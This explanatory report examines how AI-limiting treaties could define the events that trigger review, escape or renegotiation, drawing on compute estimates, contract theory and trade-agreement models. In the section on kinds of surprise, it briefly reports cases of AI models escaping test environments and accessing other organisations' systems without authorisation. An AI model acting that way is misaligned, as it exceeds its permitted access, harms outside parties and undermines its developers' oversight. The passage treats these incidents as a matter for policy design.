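# Defining the events that justify review, escape or renegotiation in AI agreements

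## What is a trigger condition, and which AI surprises would it cover?

A trigger condition is the event that must occur before a party to an agreement, or a body that the agreement creates, may use a flexibility provision, which is a clause for reconsidering, suspending or replacing the terms. Trade and arms control treaties contain many such clauses. States that agree to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will want them too, because nobody can predict with much confidence what the technology will be like in two or three years.

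Suppose two states, A and B, have agreed that no company on their territory may train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations. The best models from before the agreement took about 10²⁷, ten times the cap. Two years later, A's government learns that a laboratory in B has used 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the permitted amount, to train a model that performs as well as the old 10²⁷ models. B has broken no rule, but the parties chose the cap to keep both states well below that level of performance, and it no longer does.

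A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for decimals. To train a model, a developer feeds it data and adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) over and over. Training compute is the count of all the operations this takes. For language models a common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens,

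where a token is a word or a piece of a word in the training data. The 6 comes from counting: each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would get through that in about 17 days. Part of the appeal for governments is that an inspector can estimate the figure from the number of chips and the running time, without opening up the model.

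Training compute measures how much computation was used to train a model. Finding out what the model can do requires a capability evaluation, which is a test under stated conditions. These conditions, which include the tasks, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts it gets and the scoring method, strongly affect the result. A model that fails a programming task on one attempt with no tools may pass it on the fiftieth with a working computer. In the scenario, the cap limits training compute but A's complaint is based on evaluations, so A can be right about the model's capabilities even if the cap wasn't violated.

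### What A may do next

State A could ask for a review, which is a formal reconsideration of the terms while the obligations stay in force. Both states would keep to the 10²⁶ limit while their experts examine the new model, and the review may end with no change.

An escape goes further by letting a party depart from an obligation, usually temporarily, while staying in the agreement. A might, for example, train above the cap for twelve months but still owe B everything else it had promised, such as declarations of its large data centres and access for inspectors. The drafters must also decide whether B may exceed the cap during those months. If B may not, its government will struggle to defend the agreement at home.

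Renegotiation is bargaining over new terms to replace the existing ones. Who benefits from stalling depends on what happens to the old terms during the bargaining. If they stay in force until both states accept a replacement, a state that prefers the old cap can keep it by stalling. If they lapse on a fixed date, stalling helps a state that would rather have no cap.

Finally, A could withdraw, which means lawfully leaving the whole agreement, usually after a notice period. A stays under the cap until the notice period ends and has no obligations under the agreement afterwards. Since there are only two parties, B is then free as well. A also loses its inspectors in B, who may have been its best means of learning about the next such model.

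### The six parts of a trigger

Whichever of these A wants, its lawyers will look for a clause that allows it. A usable clause has six parts. The table gives one possible version of each for the scenario, with illustrative numbers.

| Part | What the drafters must settle | A possible version |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What has to happen | A model trained under the cap reaches the performance that the parties set the cap to prevent |
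| Indicator | Which measurable sign serves as evidence | The model equals a named 10²⁷ reference model on an agreed set of capability evaluations |
| Decider | Who determines that the event has happened | A technical panel with members from both states |
| Standard of proof | How sure the decider must be | Two separate teams run the tests and get the same result |
| Consequence | What the finding allows | A review of the cap, which stays in force |
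| Time limit | How soon a party must act, and how long the consequence lasts | A request within 90 days of the finding, and a review of at most 180 days |

The parties care about the event but can only measure the indicator. People tend to confuse the two, but they don't always match. If B's laboratory happened to train its model on the test questions, the score would rise even though the model was no more capable than before. This is a false alarm, in which the trigger fires when nothing relevant has happened. If the evaluators allow the model too few attempts, it may score poorly despite a real advance, which is a missed event.

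The choice of decider can matter more than the wording of the event. Under a self-judging clause, the party that wants to use the clause decides whether its condition is met, so A could declare the event and act on its own finding. Under the version in the table, A has to persuade a panel that includes B's experts. A may have trouble doing that even when it is right, if it learned about the model from an informant it cannot expose. (Contract theorists would call such a fact observable to A but not verifiable.)

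It makes sense to set the standard of proof and the consequence together. A review is a minor step, so thin evidence can be enough to start one. Permission to train above the cap may be impossible to take back in practice, because A keeps whatever model it trains, so B will reasonably want much stronger proof first. The time limit also matters, because without one A could hold an old finding in reserve and use it two years later to leave for an unrelated reason.

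### Three kinds of surprise

A capability surprise is a change that the parties did not expect when they signed the agreement. The change can be in what AI systems can do, what they cost to build, or who can build them. The events negotiators are likely to write down are a capability jump, an efficiency gain and a rival's breakthrough.

A capability jump occurs when models gain a new ability at an expected level of compute. For example, a laboratory might train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and find that it can break into well-defended computer networks, which no earlier model trained with that much compute could do. The compute records would look normal, so only an evaluation that tested for this ability would reveal the change.

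A jump of this sort is different from an incident. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents. Such a case may reveal an ability that nobody knew about, or it may reveal a badly sealed test environment and a model whose abilities were already known. A clause triggered by "serious incidents" would apply in both cases, but the second gives no reason to revisit a compute cap.

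A gain in algorithmic efficiency reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. In the scenario, efficiency has improved by a factor of 10²⁷ ÷ (5 × 10²⁵) = 20. If the same factor holds for larger models, a laboratory that uses the whole permitted 10²⁶ FLOP can now build a model that would once have taken 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the compute of the best models from before the agreement. The unchanged limit therefore restricts capability much less than it did when the parties agreed to it.

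A rival's breakthrough changes who can build the systems. The rival may be the other party, a state that never signed, or a company. Governments and firms already plan around this possibility. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown of AI development in September 2026, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If the United States signed a cap based on that estimate and Chinese chipmakers caught up in two years, it would face a capability surprise before any AI model had changed. It would also have to prove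 that they had caught up, which China would have good reasons to hide.

One event can fit under more than one heading. The model in the scenario is an efficiency gain, and because the laboratory is in B, A also sees it as a rival's breakthrough. If the laboratory publishes its method, the problem of a rival's breakthrough largely goes away, but the efficiency problem gets worse because everyone can now use the method.

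Knowing the kind of surprise also doesn't settle whether the terms should be tightened or loosened. In response to the new model, A's safety officials could ask for a lower cap, perhaps 5 × 10²⁴, which would restore the original margin if the factor of 20 holds at that scale. A's defence officials could instead ask for permission to train something stronger. Bessent made the second kind of argument in November, when he said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had taken the opposite position in September, in a post quoted by ABC News: "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." Good news can also support looser terms, for example if progress stalls or evaluations show that models above the cap are less dangerous than the parties feared.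 A clause that could only raise the cap would therefore decide the direction of the change in advance, which is one reason to make review the first step.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No binding treaty caps frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, although researchers have published draft treaties that would. When President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in late September 2026, the two leading AI powers reached no formal AI agreement, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted. They did agree to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents, which Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House both announced.

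*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments, which match closely but name their subject differently. The White House wrote of "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred term for all AI, while the Chinese State Council wrote of "AI". The White House also promised the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese side "in" November. Neither difference matters much for a conversation, but the parties to a treaty limiting the technology would have to agree on what the technology is.

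The incident channel leaves most of the six parts of a trigger undefined. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out that the White House fact sheet does not define an "incident". Before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for incidents that count as national security threats, but neither government has said publicly whether that became the test. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it equally unclear what notice each side would owe the other. Public statements also did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). This vagueness is tolerable in a hotline, where a false alarm leads only to an awkward call, but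 it would be a serious defect in a clause that released a state from a training cap.

Bessent raised expectations for the November exchange in a speech on 10 November, when he said that the dialogue would cover the direct alert channel and methods for testing advanced models, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The clearest result, which Bessent described the next day, was that both leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human taking part. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but that phrase is best treated with caution because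 it does not appear in AsiaOne's account of what Bessent said. BigGo Finance also reported Trump as saying that the two leaders had discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it.

Neither government appears to have published an account of a separate session of the dialogue, so it is hard to tell whether officials compared testing methods. Nothing reported from Shenzhen limits training or specifies an event that would reopen any terms. A quick change would be politically difficult, since at the same gathering Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

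Within the United States, the closest thing to an agreement on frontier AI is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which SpaceX owns, signed it on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino, the accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models: internal controls that monitor the models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

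The accord does not seem to have a revision clause. Mascellino's fairly detailed summary mentions none, and neither does Basu (2026), whose *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* describes a deliberately light-touch, one-page pact. Two provisions come close. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which would let them respond informally to a surprise, and the text leaves room for turning the measures into law later. As Mascellino and Basu describe them, neither provision depends on a particular event.

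In a sense the signatories have little use for an escape clause, because the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and a company could stop complying whenever it wanted, though Trump called the accord "morally binding". In early December the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, but they face no penalty for missing that date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

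## Why can an agreement not list every event in advance?

Economists have studied this problem, which they call incomplete contracts, since the 1980s. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every situation that could arise. Actual contracts, according to Hart's published Nobel prize lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), are "poorly worded, ambiguous, and leave out important things".

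Hart's main example is a power plant that builds next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for its coal. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities, and nobody can say at the start which of them will matter. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the problem. High-ash coal is cheaper for the mine to produce but more expensive for the plant to burn, and the contract allows it. The plant can ask to renegotiate, but the mine's owner can charge a great deal for cleaner coal because the plant has no other supplier nearby, a problem economists call hold-up.

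State A is in much the same position as the power plant. B's new model complies with the terms of the cap, so B will want something in return for any concession.

Hart and Sanford Grossman concluded in 1986 that the important question about an incomplete contract is who may decide whatever the text leaves out. They called the right to decide the residual control right. It belongs to the owner of the asset, so the power plant in Hart's example could protect itself by buying the mine. A doesn't have that option, because B keeps control over every laboratory on its territory. But A can try to depend less on B, just as the power plant might build at an equal distance from several mines and accept higher transport costs. A might keep idle chips and trained staff ready to resume large training runs, though this would make B nervous and the agreement less useful to both.

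### Unforeseen, unwritten and unprovable events

According to *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999), economists usually blame gaps in contracts on the costs of foreseeing events, describing them in the text, and getting a court to enforce the terms. All three affect AI agreements, but they call for different remedies.

Some events are impossible to describe beforehand. Drafters working in 2020 would probably have limited the compute used to train a model but not the compute it uses to answer a question, because few people expected large gains from letting models reason for longer. Today's drafters presumably have blind spots too, but they can still decide who will respond to an event they cannot name. Hart cites a study of venture capital contracts by Kaplan and Strömberg, who found that control often depends on verifiable measures of financial performance.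 For instance, the investor may take over the board if earnings fall below a stated level. Such a clause specifies who will be in charge after bad news and leaves them to decide what to do.

The parties can also limit what they will bargain over later. Hart and Moore (2004), in *Agreeing Now to Agree Later*, treat a contract as a list of outcomes, and the parties commit not to consider any outcome that is not on it. A and B might agree that any future cap must lie between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP and that inspections will continue whatever happens, and decide the rest when they know more.

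Other events are easy to foresee but take too much work to write down. Negotiators know, for example, that algorithms will improve. But suppose the right cap depends on five things, such as algorithmic efficiency and chip quality, and each may turn out low, medium or high. The parties would then have to bargain over a separate cap for each of 3⁵ = 243 combinations. *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2002) models gaps in contracts as a result of the cost of describing the world and the parties' behaviour. In this model, the best contract may be incomplete in two ways. It may be rigid, meaning that obligations don't vary enough with circumstances, as with a 10²⁶ cap that stays the same however much algorithms improve. Or it may leave discretion, meaning that it doesn't describe the parties' behaviour in enough detail, as with a promise to train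 models "responsibly".

Small writing costs can have this effect too. *Optimally Coarse Contracts* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2023) studies a contract in which one party chooses how finely to distinguish the other's actions. If telling similar actions apart is even slightly costly, the best contract specifies only a finite number of them out of a continuous range. This is some reason to expect AI agreements to have one or two compute thresholds instead of a smooth scale, even if the drafters are very good.

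The remaining obstacle is proving that an event happened. An event is observable if the parties can see it, and verifiable if they can prove it to the court or other third party that enforces the contract. The economists Rubinstein and Wolinsky credit this distinction to Grossman and Hart's 1986 paper. In 1988 Hart and John Moore studied parties who know in advance what they might trade but cannot prove to a court what it turned out to be worth. This difficulty is common in employment. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) point out that courts can enforce performance pay only if they can verify the performance, and that suitable measures are hard to find.

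In an AI agreement, the typical case is that government A learns of a breakthrough by its rival, government B, from an informant A cannot expose. Both governments know of the breakthrough, but B has no reason to help A prove it.

"Verifiable" in this sense is different from verification in arms control, which means gathering evidence about whether a party is complying. An inspector who counts the chips in B's data centres is doing verification. The count is then observable to A, but it becomes verifiable in the economists' sense only if whoever applies the terms will accept the inspector's report as proof. Even then, the count would not settle A's complaint, which is about what the new model can do.

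### What a missing trigger costs

Suppose that in ordinary times restraint is worth +4 a year to each state, because each is safer when the other keeps to the cap. After a real surprise, restraint is worth −6 to each, perhaps because both need stronger models to defend their networks against a third country. Release from the cap is worth 0 to each. The probability of a surprise in any year is 0.2.

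A fully contingent agreement, which keeps the cap in ordinary times and lifts it after a surprise, is worth

0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.2

to each state. A rigid agreement, which keeps the cap whatever happens, is worth

0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−6) = 2.0.

The trigger is therefore worth 1.2 a year to each state. If negotiating and running it costs more than that, the states should sign the rigid version, which is still better than no agreement as long as the probability of a surprise is below 0.4.

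A self-judging trigger is the easiest to write, but whether it works depends on what a state would gain or lose by making a false claim. Suppose that a claim releases only the state that makes it, and that a year's head start in ordinary times is worth 7 to that state and −3 to the state still under the cap. The table shows the payoffs in ordinary times, with state A's first.

| | B keeps to the cap | B falsely claims a surprise |
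|---|---|---|
| A keeps to the cap | 4, 4 | −3, 7 |
| A falsely claims a surprise | 7, −3 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A gains 3 by making a false claim, and B is in the same position. If they think only about the current year, both will claim a surprise every time and the agreement will be worth 0, which is worse than the rigid version. If a claim released both states at once, a false one would turn 4 into 0 and neither would want to make it. Unfortunately, a simultaneous release on paper may not be simultaneous in practice. A could prepare a large training run in secret, claim a surprise on the day it was ready, and get most of the head start anyway. (Economists who model escape clauses often put a price on each use for this reason.)

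A and B may not need a trigger. After a surprise that costs each of them 6, they can agree to lift the cap, and a rigid agreement then gives each state the full 3.2, less the cost of the talks. Because they would need talks only about one year in five, waiting may well be cheaper than writing a trigger at the start. *Costly contracting in a long-term relationship* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2008) analyses this choice between writing contingencies into a contract and making new contracts as events arise.

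Agreeing to lift the cap is harder when the surprise hurts only one side. Suppose B makes the breakthrough, so restraint is now worth −6 to A but still +4 to B. A asks to lift the cap, but B refuses because it would lose 4. Together they get −2 with the cap and 0 without it, so both can gain from a deal. For example, A could pay B 5 to lift the cap, which would leave A with −5 instead of −6 and B with 5 instead of 4. If A is always the state at risk and bargaining always succeeds at that price, the rigid agreement produces the same total as the contingent one, 6.4 a year, but A gets 2.2 of it and B gets 4.2.

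Hart notes that the standard models assume both sides know what is at stake and neither is short of funds. Neither assumption is safe here. Suppose B cannot tell whether A's loss from the cap is 6 or 12, and thinks the two equally likely. If B asks for slightly less than 6, A will always pay. If B asks for slightly less than 12, A will pay half the time, and otherwise B keeps the 4 it gets from the cap, so B can expect about 8. B therefore asks for nearly 12, and the talks fail whenever A's loss is 6, even though a payment of 5 would have made both states better off. A can't solve this by telling B that its loss is only 6, because A would say the same if the loss were 12.

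A may also have no way to compensate B. Governments rarely sell their security for cash, and B might not believe a promise to share the benefits later. Hart describes a business that will earn $100 next year if its investor leaves it alone, but whose assets would sell for $60 now. The investor sells because nothing can force the manager to hand over any of the $100 once it arrives. Similarly, if A offered B future access to the model A wanted to train, B would worry that A might not provide it.

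The treaty could at least settle who makes the offers. If A may make a single offer that B can only accept or reject, A will offer slightly more than 4. If B makes the offer, it will ask for slightly less than 6. Hart discusses contracts that assign bargaining power this way but reports that there are few of them.

### Message games

In the one-sided case, both states may know that the surprise is real, and in theory a procedure could make them admit it. Moore and Repullo showed in 1988 how to design such a procedure, called a message game, in which the parties make statements that they can challenge at a price. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) explains the idea with an example from Hart and Moore.

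A seller has a good that is worth either 14 or 10 to a buyer. Both know which, but no court can check, and they want the buyer to pay the true value. Under their contract, the buyer announces the value and pays that amount, but the seller can challenge an announcement of 10. If the seller does, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and may then buy the good for 6. If the buyer accepts, the seller gets both the 6 and the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller must pay 9 to the third party, and the buyer and seller each get the good with probability one half.

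The price of 6 separates liars from honest buyers. By this point the buyer has already paid the fine, so only the rest matters:

| Buyer's choice after a challenge | Good worth 14 | Good worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept at a price of 6 | 14 − 6 = 8 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Refuse, and get the good half the time | 14 ÷ 2 = 7 | 10 ÷ 2 = 5 |

The seller can work out that a buyer who lied will accept and a buyer who told the truth will refuse. The seller gets 9 + 6 = 15 instead of 10 by challenging a lie, but 5 − 9 = −4 by challenging the truth, and therefore challenges only lies. A buyer who lies about a good worth 14 ends up with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1, compared with 0 for telling the truth. So the buyer tells the truth, nobody pays a fine, and the court never has to learn the value.

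Maskin and Tirole extended this approach to events that nobody can describe in advance. They argue that the parties care only about payoffs. If the parties can assign probabilities to their future payoffs, they can write the contract in those terms and fill in the physical details after the event, using a message game that gives them an incentive to report truthfully. The A and B example already assumes that the states can assign such probabilities, since it puts a probability of 0.2 on a loss of 6 without specifying the cause. On this view, states that can do the calculation can also obtain the 3.2.

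One limit of Maskin and Tirole's theorem matters for AI. A message game can bring out only facts that affect what the parties want at the time. Their example is a worker whose widgets turn out blue after hard work and red after shirking, when the customer doesn't care about colour. A contract that mentions colour can reward effort directly. If nobody foresaw the colours, the parties have to tie pay to the widget's quality, which depends partly on luck. Suppose A and B want to be more lenient about an accidental efficiency gain than about one that B's laboratory pursued to get round the cap. Once the model exists, how the gain came about may not affect what either state wants. A and B would then have to say in advance what evidence distinguishes the two kinds of gain.

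Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, responded to Maskin and Tirole with a model in which contracts remain incomplete, chiefly because the parties can renegotiate. A message game relies on threats that would hurt both parties if carried out, such as large fines that go to an outsider. If a dispute got that far, the buyer and seller would do better to cancel the contract and share the money. Maskin and Tirole acknowledge that a party who has lied might gain by making a valid challenge fail, because it could then bargain for part of the challenger's fine.

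They also propose ways round it. The parties could register the contract publicly and promise a large payment to whichever of them reports a secret second deal. If at least one party dislikes risk, a suitable lottery between the two can replace the fine to an outsider. Hart accepts much of this. Rescuing the theory of incomplete contracts requires assuming that both parties are indifferent to risk, cannot use third parties and can always renegotiate, and Hart does not "feel very comfortable" with these assumptions. The last two seem much more plausible for states than for firms. Two governments can replace a treaty whenever both consent, no higher authority can hold them to the old one, and it is hard to imagine either paying a ruinous fine to an outsider.

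Aghion and colleagues question a different assumption, that both parties know the facts for certain. In their model, the buyer and seller each receive a slightly unreliable signal of the good's value, and the buyer's is much more accurate. Suppose the buyer always reported its signal honestly. A seller who received a signal of 14 but heard the buyer report 10 would conclude that its own signal was probably wrong and would not challenge the report. A buyer who expected this would report 10 even after a signal of 14. Consistent honesty therefore cannot be an equilibrium, however small the errors are, and letting the parties randomise doesn't restore even approximate honesty. Under another pattern of small errors, there is also an equilibrium in which the buyer always reports 10 and the seller never challenges.

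This problem is likely to be serious for AI, because B knows far more about its own laboratories than A does. If B denies a breakthrough, A's analysts must weigh that denial against a rumour or an intercepted message, and they may well hold back.

Experimental evidence supports this. *Subgame Perfect Implementation under Approximate Common Knowledge* (Aghion 2012) reported a laboratory test in which small departures from perfect information caused large and persistent failures of truth-telling. However, *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, argues that each party typically knows its own preferences better than anyone else does, and considers only errors that fit this pattern. This restriction is reasonable, but it may not fix this particular game, because the buyer in the example already has better information about the good's value and still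 has a reason to lie.

Hart bases his judgment more on practice than on theorems. Eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole's paper, he knew of no contract that used such a game, and he concluded that people are not rational enough for the theory to apply. Rival governments seem unlikely to be the first to try one on a matter of national security.

### Agreements that no court enforces

Governments already use incomplete agreements in trade. In *Trade Agreements as Endogenously Incomplete Contracts*, Horn, Maggi and Staiger (2010) argue that contracting costs help explain several features of real trade agreements. The gaps are "endogenous" because they result from the model rather than being assumed. Since contracting is costly, the best agreement may leave some things out. A vague clause or an omission may therefore be sensible drafting, but someone has to deal with the gap later. Maggi wrote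 in the NBER Reporter (2011) that most disputes in the World Trade Organization (WTO) concern vague provisions or matters the text does not address. He suggested that one role of the WTO's court may be to complete the agreement.

A and B would probably have no such court. But legal enforcement is only one way to sustain cooperation, as Scott notes in *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts*, and courts often lack the information to judge what the parties did. Battigalli and Maggi's 2008 paper also covers self-enforcing contracts, which hold because each party would lose more if the relationship ended than it could gain by cheating.

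Without a court, A and B can act on facts that they could never prove. If B sees that A's claim of a surprise is false, it can stop cooperating without convincing anyone else. Suppose that a surprise may occur in any year, that a release lasts for one year, and that a single false claim ends the agreement for good. A false claim gains A 3 at once (7 instead of 4) and costs it 3.2 in every later year. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much A values a payoff next year relative to the same payoff now. Honesty is worthwhile for A if

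3 ≤ 3.2 × δ ÷ (1 − δ),

which is true when δ is at least about 0.48.

A rigid agreement is harder to sustain. Suppose the surprise hurts only A and B refuses to release it. Staying costs A 6 this year, and by leaving it gives up an agreement worth only 2.0 in each later year. If leaving is worth 0, A will stay only if

6 ≤ 2.0 × δ ÷ (1 − δ),

or δ is at least 0.75. For values of δ between 0.48 and 0.75, then, a trigger that no court could apply would keep A in an agreement that it would otherwise leave.

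This calculation assumes that B can punish a false claim, and a large enough lead in AI might make that impossible. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that a year's head start would protect A from any later loss. The expected loss from cheating then falls to 0.4 × 3.2 = 1.28 a year, and A will be honest only if δ is at least 0.70. The calculation also assumes that B can tell whether the surprise is real. If A bases its claim on secret intelligence about a third country, B has to guess and will sometimes punish an honest claim or let a false one pass.

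## What does it cost to set a trigger too low or too high?

If B cannot tell whether A's surprise is real, the agreement can let A escape without proving it but charge A for escaping. A then has to decide whether escaping is worth the charge. Economists developed this idea for trade agreements, most of which let a government escape from a promise such as a tariff cut.

### Putting a price on escape

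Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, model two countries that set trade barriers against each other each year. Firms in each country press their government for protection, and the strength of that pressure changes unpredictably. Each government knows how much pressure it faces this year but not how much the other faces, and neither can predict the pressure in later years. Each does best if it alone raises barriers, but both do better when both keep barriers low than when both raise them.

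Each year a government can comply, pay a price to escape for that year, or raise its barriers without paying, which ends cooperation for good. It complies if the gain from higher barriers is smaller than the price. If the gain is larger, it pays and returns the next year with its reputation intact. But once the price exceeds what future cooperation is worth, a government under heavy pressure will leave instead.

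The institution in this model only confirms that the escaping government has paid and informs the other government. Nobody checks whether the pressure is real. No court has to collect the payment, because a government that refuses to pay loses the agreement.

The numbers for A and B show how narrow the range of workable prices can be. Suppose that only A is ever at risk of a surprise, with a probability of 0.2 a year, and that A pays B a price k whenever it escapes. In an ordinary year a head start still gains A 3, so a price below 3 invites false claims. In a surprise year escape saves A 6, so A will never pay more than that. A can also leave for good without paying. Staying is worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × k, or 3.2 − 0.2k, in each later year, so A prefers paying to leaving only if

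k ≤ (3.2 − 0.2k) × δ ÷ (1 − δ),

where δ is again the value A puts on next year's payoff relative to this year's. When δ is 0.6, the ceiling is about 3.7 and the price has to lie between 3 and 3.7. When δ is 0.5, the ceiling drops to about 2.7, which is below the floor, so no price works. A cheaper clause would keep A in the agreement, but only as a state that escapes every year.

Rosendorff and Milner expect the same pattern in trade, with governments most often using the form of escape that requires them to give up the least. Antidumping duties, which are taxes on imports that a government considers unfairly cheap, don't require the compensation that the main escape clause does. Governments used them more than two thousand times between 1970 and 2001. That fits the prediction, though antidumping duties are surely popular for other reasons too.

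Rosendorff and Milner also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach. If the terms will bind for decades, each side has a reason to hold out for a better deal. The chance to escape later makes the initial bargain matter less.

An AI agreement may lack several features that this model assumes. A government that escapes from a tariff promise can lower the tariff again, leaving the two countries roughly where they started, whereas A would keep any AI model it trained above the cap. The model also assumes that the game repeats on the same terms, but a lasting lead in AI would change those terms. Finally, a government that raises one tariff can easily compensate its trading partner by cutting another. A has no equally convenient way to compensate its partner, although it could accept extra inspections or a lower cap afterwards.

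Rosendorff and Milner note that some arms control agreements, such as the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, had no such escape mechanism. They attribute escape clauses to uncertainty about domestic politics, and this uncertainty is high in trade. In an AI agreement, the uncertainty would mostly be about technology and the other side's laboratories.

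### When only one side knows the truth

*Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger 2005) presents a related model, in which a treaty sets a ceiling on tariffs and an escape clause allows a higher ceiling in exceptional times. Only the government itself knows how much political pressure it faces. If a government gives up nothing by using the higher ceiling, it will always claim that times are exceptional, and the lower ceiling will have no effect. Similarly, if parties to an AI agreement could decide for themselves when to escape from a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP to one of 10²⁷, and gave up nothing by doing so, the effective cap would be 10²⁷ FLOP.

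Bagwell and Staiger consider three ways to make escape less attractive, including a payment to the trading partner and a requirement that the escaping government set its tariff exactly at the higher level. The requirement hurts a government that is under little pressure and would have preferred a lower tariff. For AI, the closest equivalent might be an obligation to use the extra compute for the stated emergency, such as defending networks, though B would have to be able to check this.

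The remaining option is a waiting period. Under WTO rules, a government that has used the escape clause to protect an industry must wait as long as that protection lasted before using the clause for that industry again. This probably works less well for A. In the example, A loses at most 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 on average for each year without the clause, so the wait would have to last at least three years to outweigh a false claim worth 3. An honest A would also go without the clause's protection during those years. If a single escape is enough to win a lasting lead, no waiting period will deter a false claim.

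In this model, too, the pressure each year is independent of earlier years, and both governments know the odds of each level of pressure. Nobody knows the odds of a breakthrough in AI, and one breakthrough may make the next more likely.

The discussion so far has assumed that no investigation can reveal the truth. Beshkar and Bond (2017), in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, assume instead that one can, at a cost. In their model, a government may do as it likes below a cap but must prove its case to exceed it. Raising the cap saves on investigations but lets each government do more harm to the other. The best cap is therefore lower when a government's free choices do more damage abroad or when investigations cost less.

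WTO data fit this fairly well. In 2007, governments had tariffs below their caps in 54 percent of the product sectors that Beshkar and Bond examined. Caps were lower and governments used the escape clause more often in sectors where the importing country had more power over world prices and could do its partners more harm.

Because training a dangerous model could do great harm abroad, the theory favours a low cap on AI, with proof required to exceed it. That proof may be harder to get than in trade, where the escaping government investigates injury to its own industry. If country A wants to escape because of a breakthrough in country B, the evidence is inside B's laboratories. Beshkar and Bond also assume that an investigation always finds the truth, but no AI test or intelligence report is that reliable.

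### Triggers as noisy alarms

When the evidence can be wrong, a trigger can miss real surprises and fire when there are none. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a real surprise in a given year. The indicator detects 90 percent of real surprises, but it also fires in 10 percent of the years without one. Over 1,000 such years, it would catch 90 of the 100 real surprises and also fire in 90 of the 900 uneventful years. Only half of its firings would therefore reflect a real surprise, even though the indicator seems quite accurate.

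The drafters could add a second, equally accurate indicator whose errors are independent of the first's. The result depends on whether both indicators must be met or only one.

| Rule | Surprises caught, out of 100 | False alarms in 900 uneventful years | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Both of two indicators | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Either of two indicators | 99 | 171 | 37% |

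Requiring both indicators raises the share of alarms that are correct to 90 percent, but the share of events missed rises from 10 percent to 19 percent. If a false alarm costs F and a missed event costs M, then over the 1,000 years using one indicator costs 90F + 10M, requiring both costs 9F + 19M, and accepting either costs 171F + M. Requiring both costs least when M is less than nine times F, and accepting either costs least when M is more than that.

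The better rule therefore depends on what the trigger does. In the earlier example, each state loses 4 if the cap is lifted on both by mistake (F) and 6 if it stays in place after a shared surprise (M). M is only 1.5 times F, so release from the cap should require both indicators. A needless review might take up staff time worth 0.1 to each state. If a missed review would leave the loss of 6 in place, M is 60 times F, and either indicator should be enough to start a review.

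The 90 percent figure holds only if the errors are independent, and independent errors are hard to find in AI. Two capability evaluations may use similar tasks, and if a laboratory trains its model on leaked answers, both scores will go up. Two intelligence agencies may rely on the same informant. Compute records and test scores may both come from the laboratory under investigation, even though they look like separate kinds of evidence.

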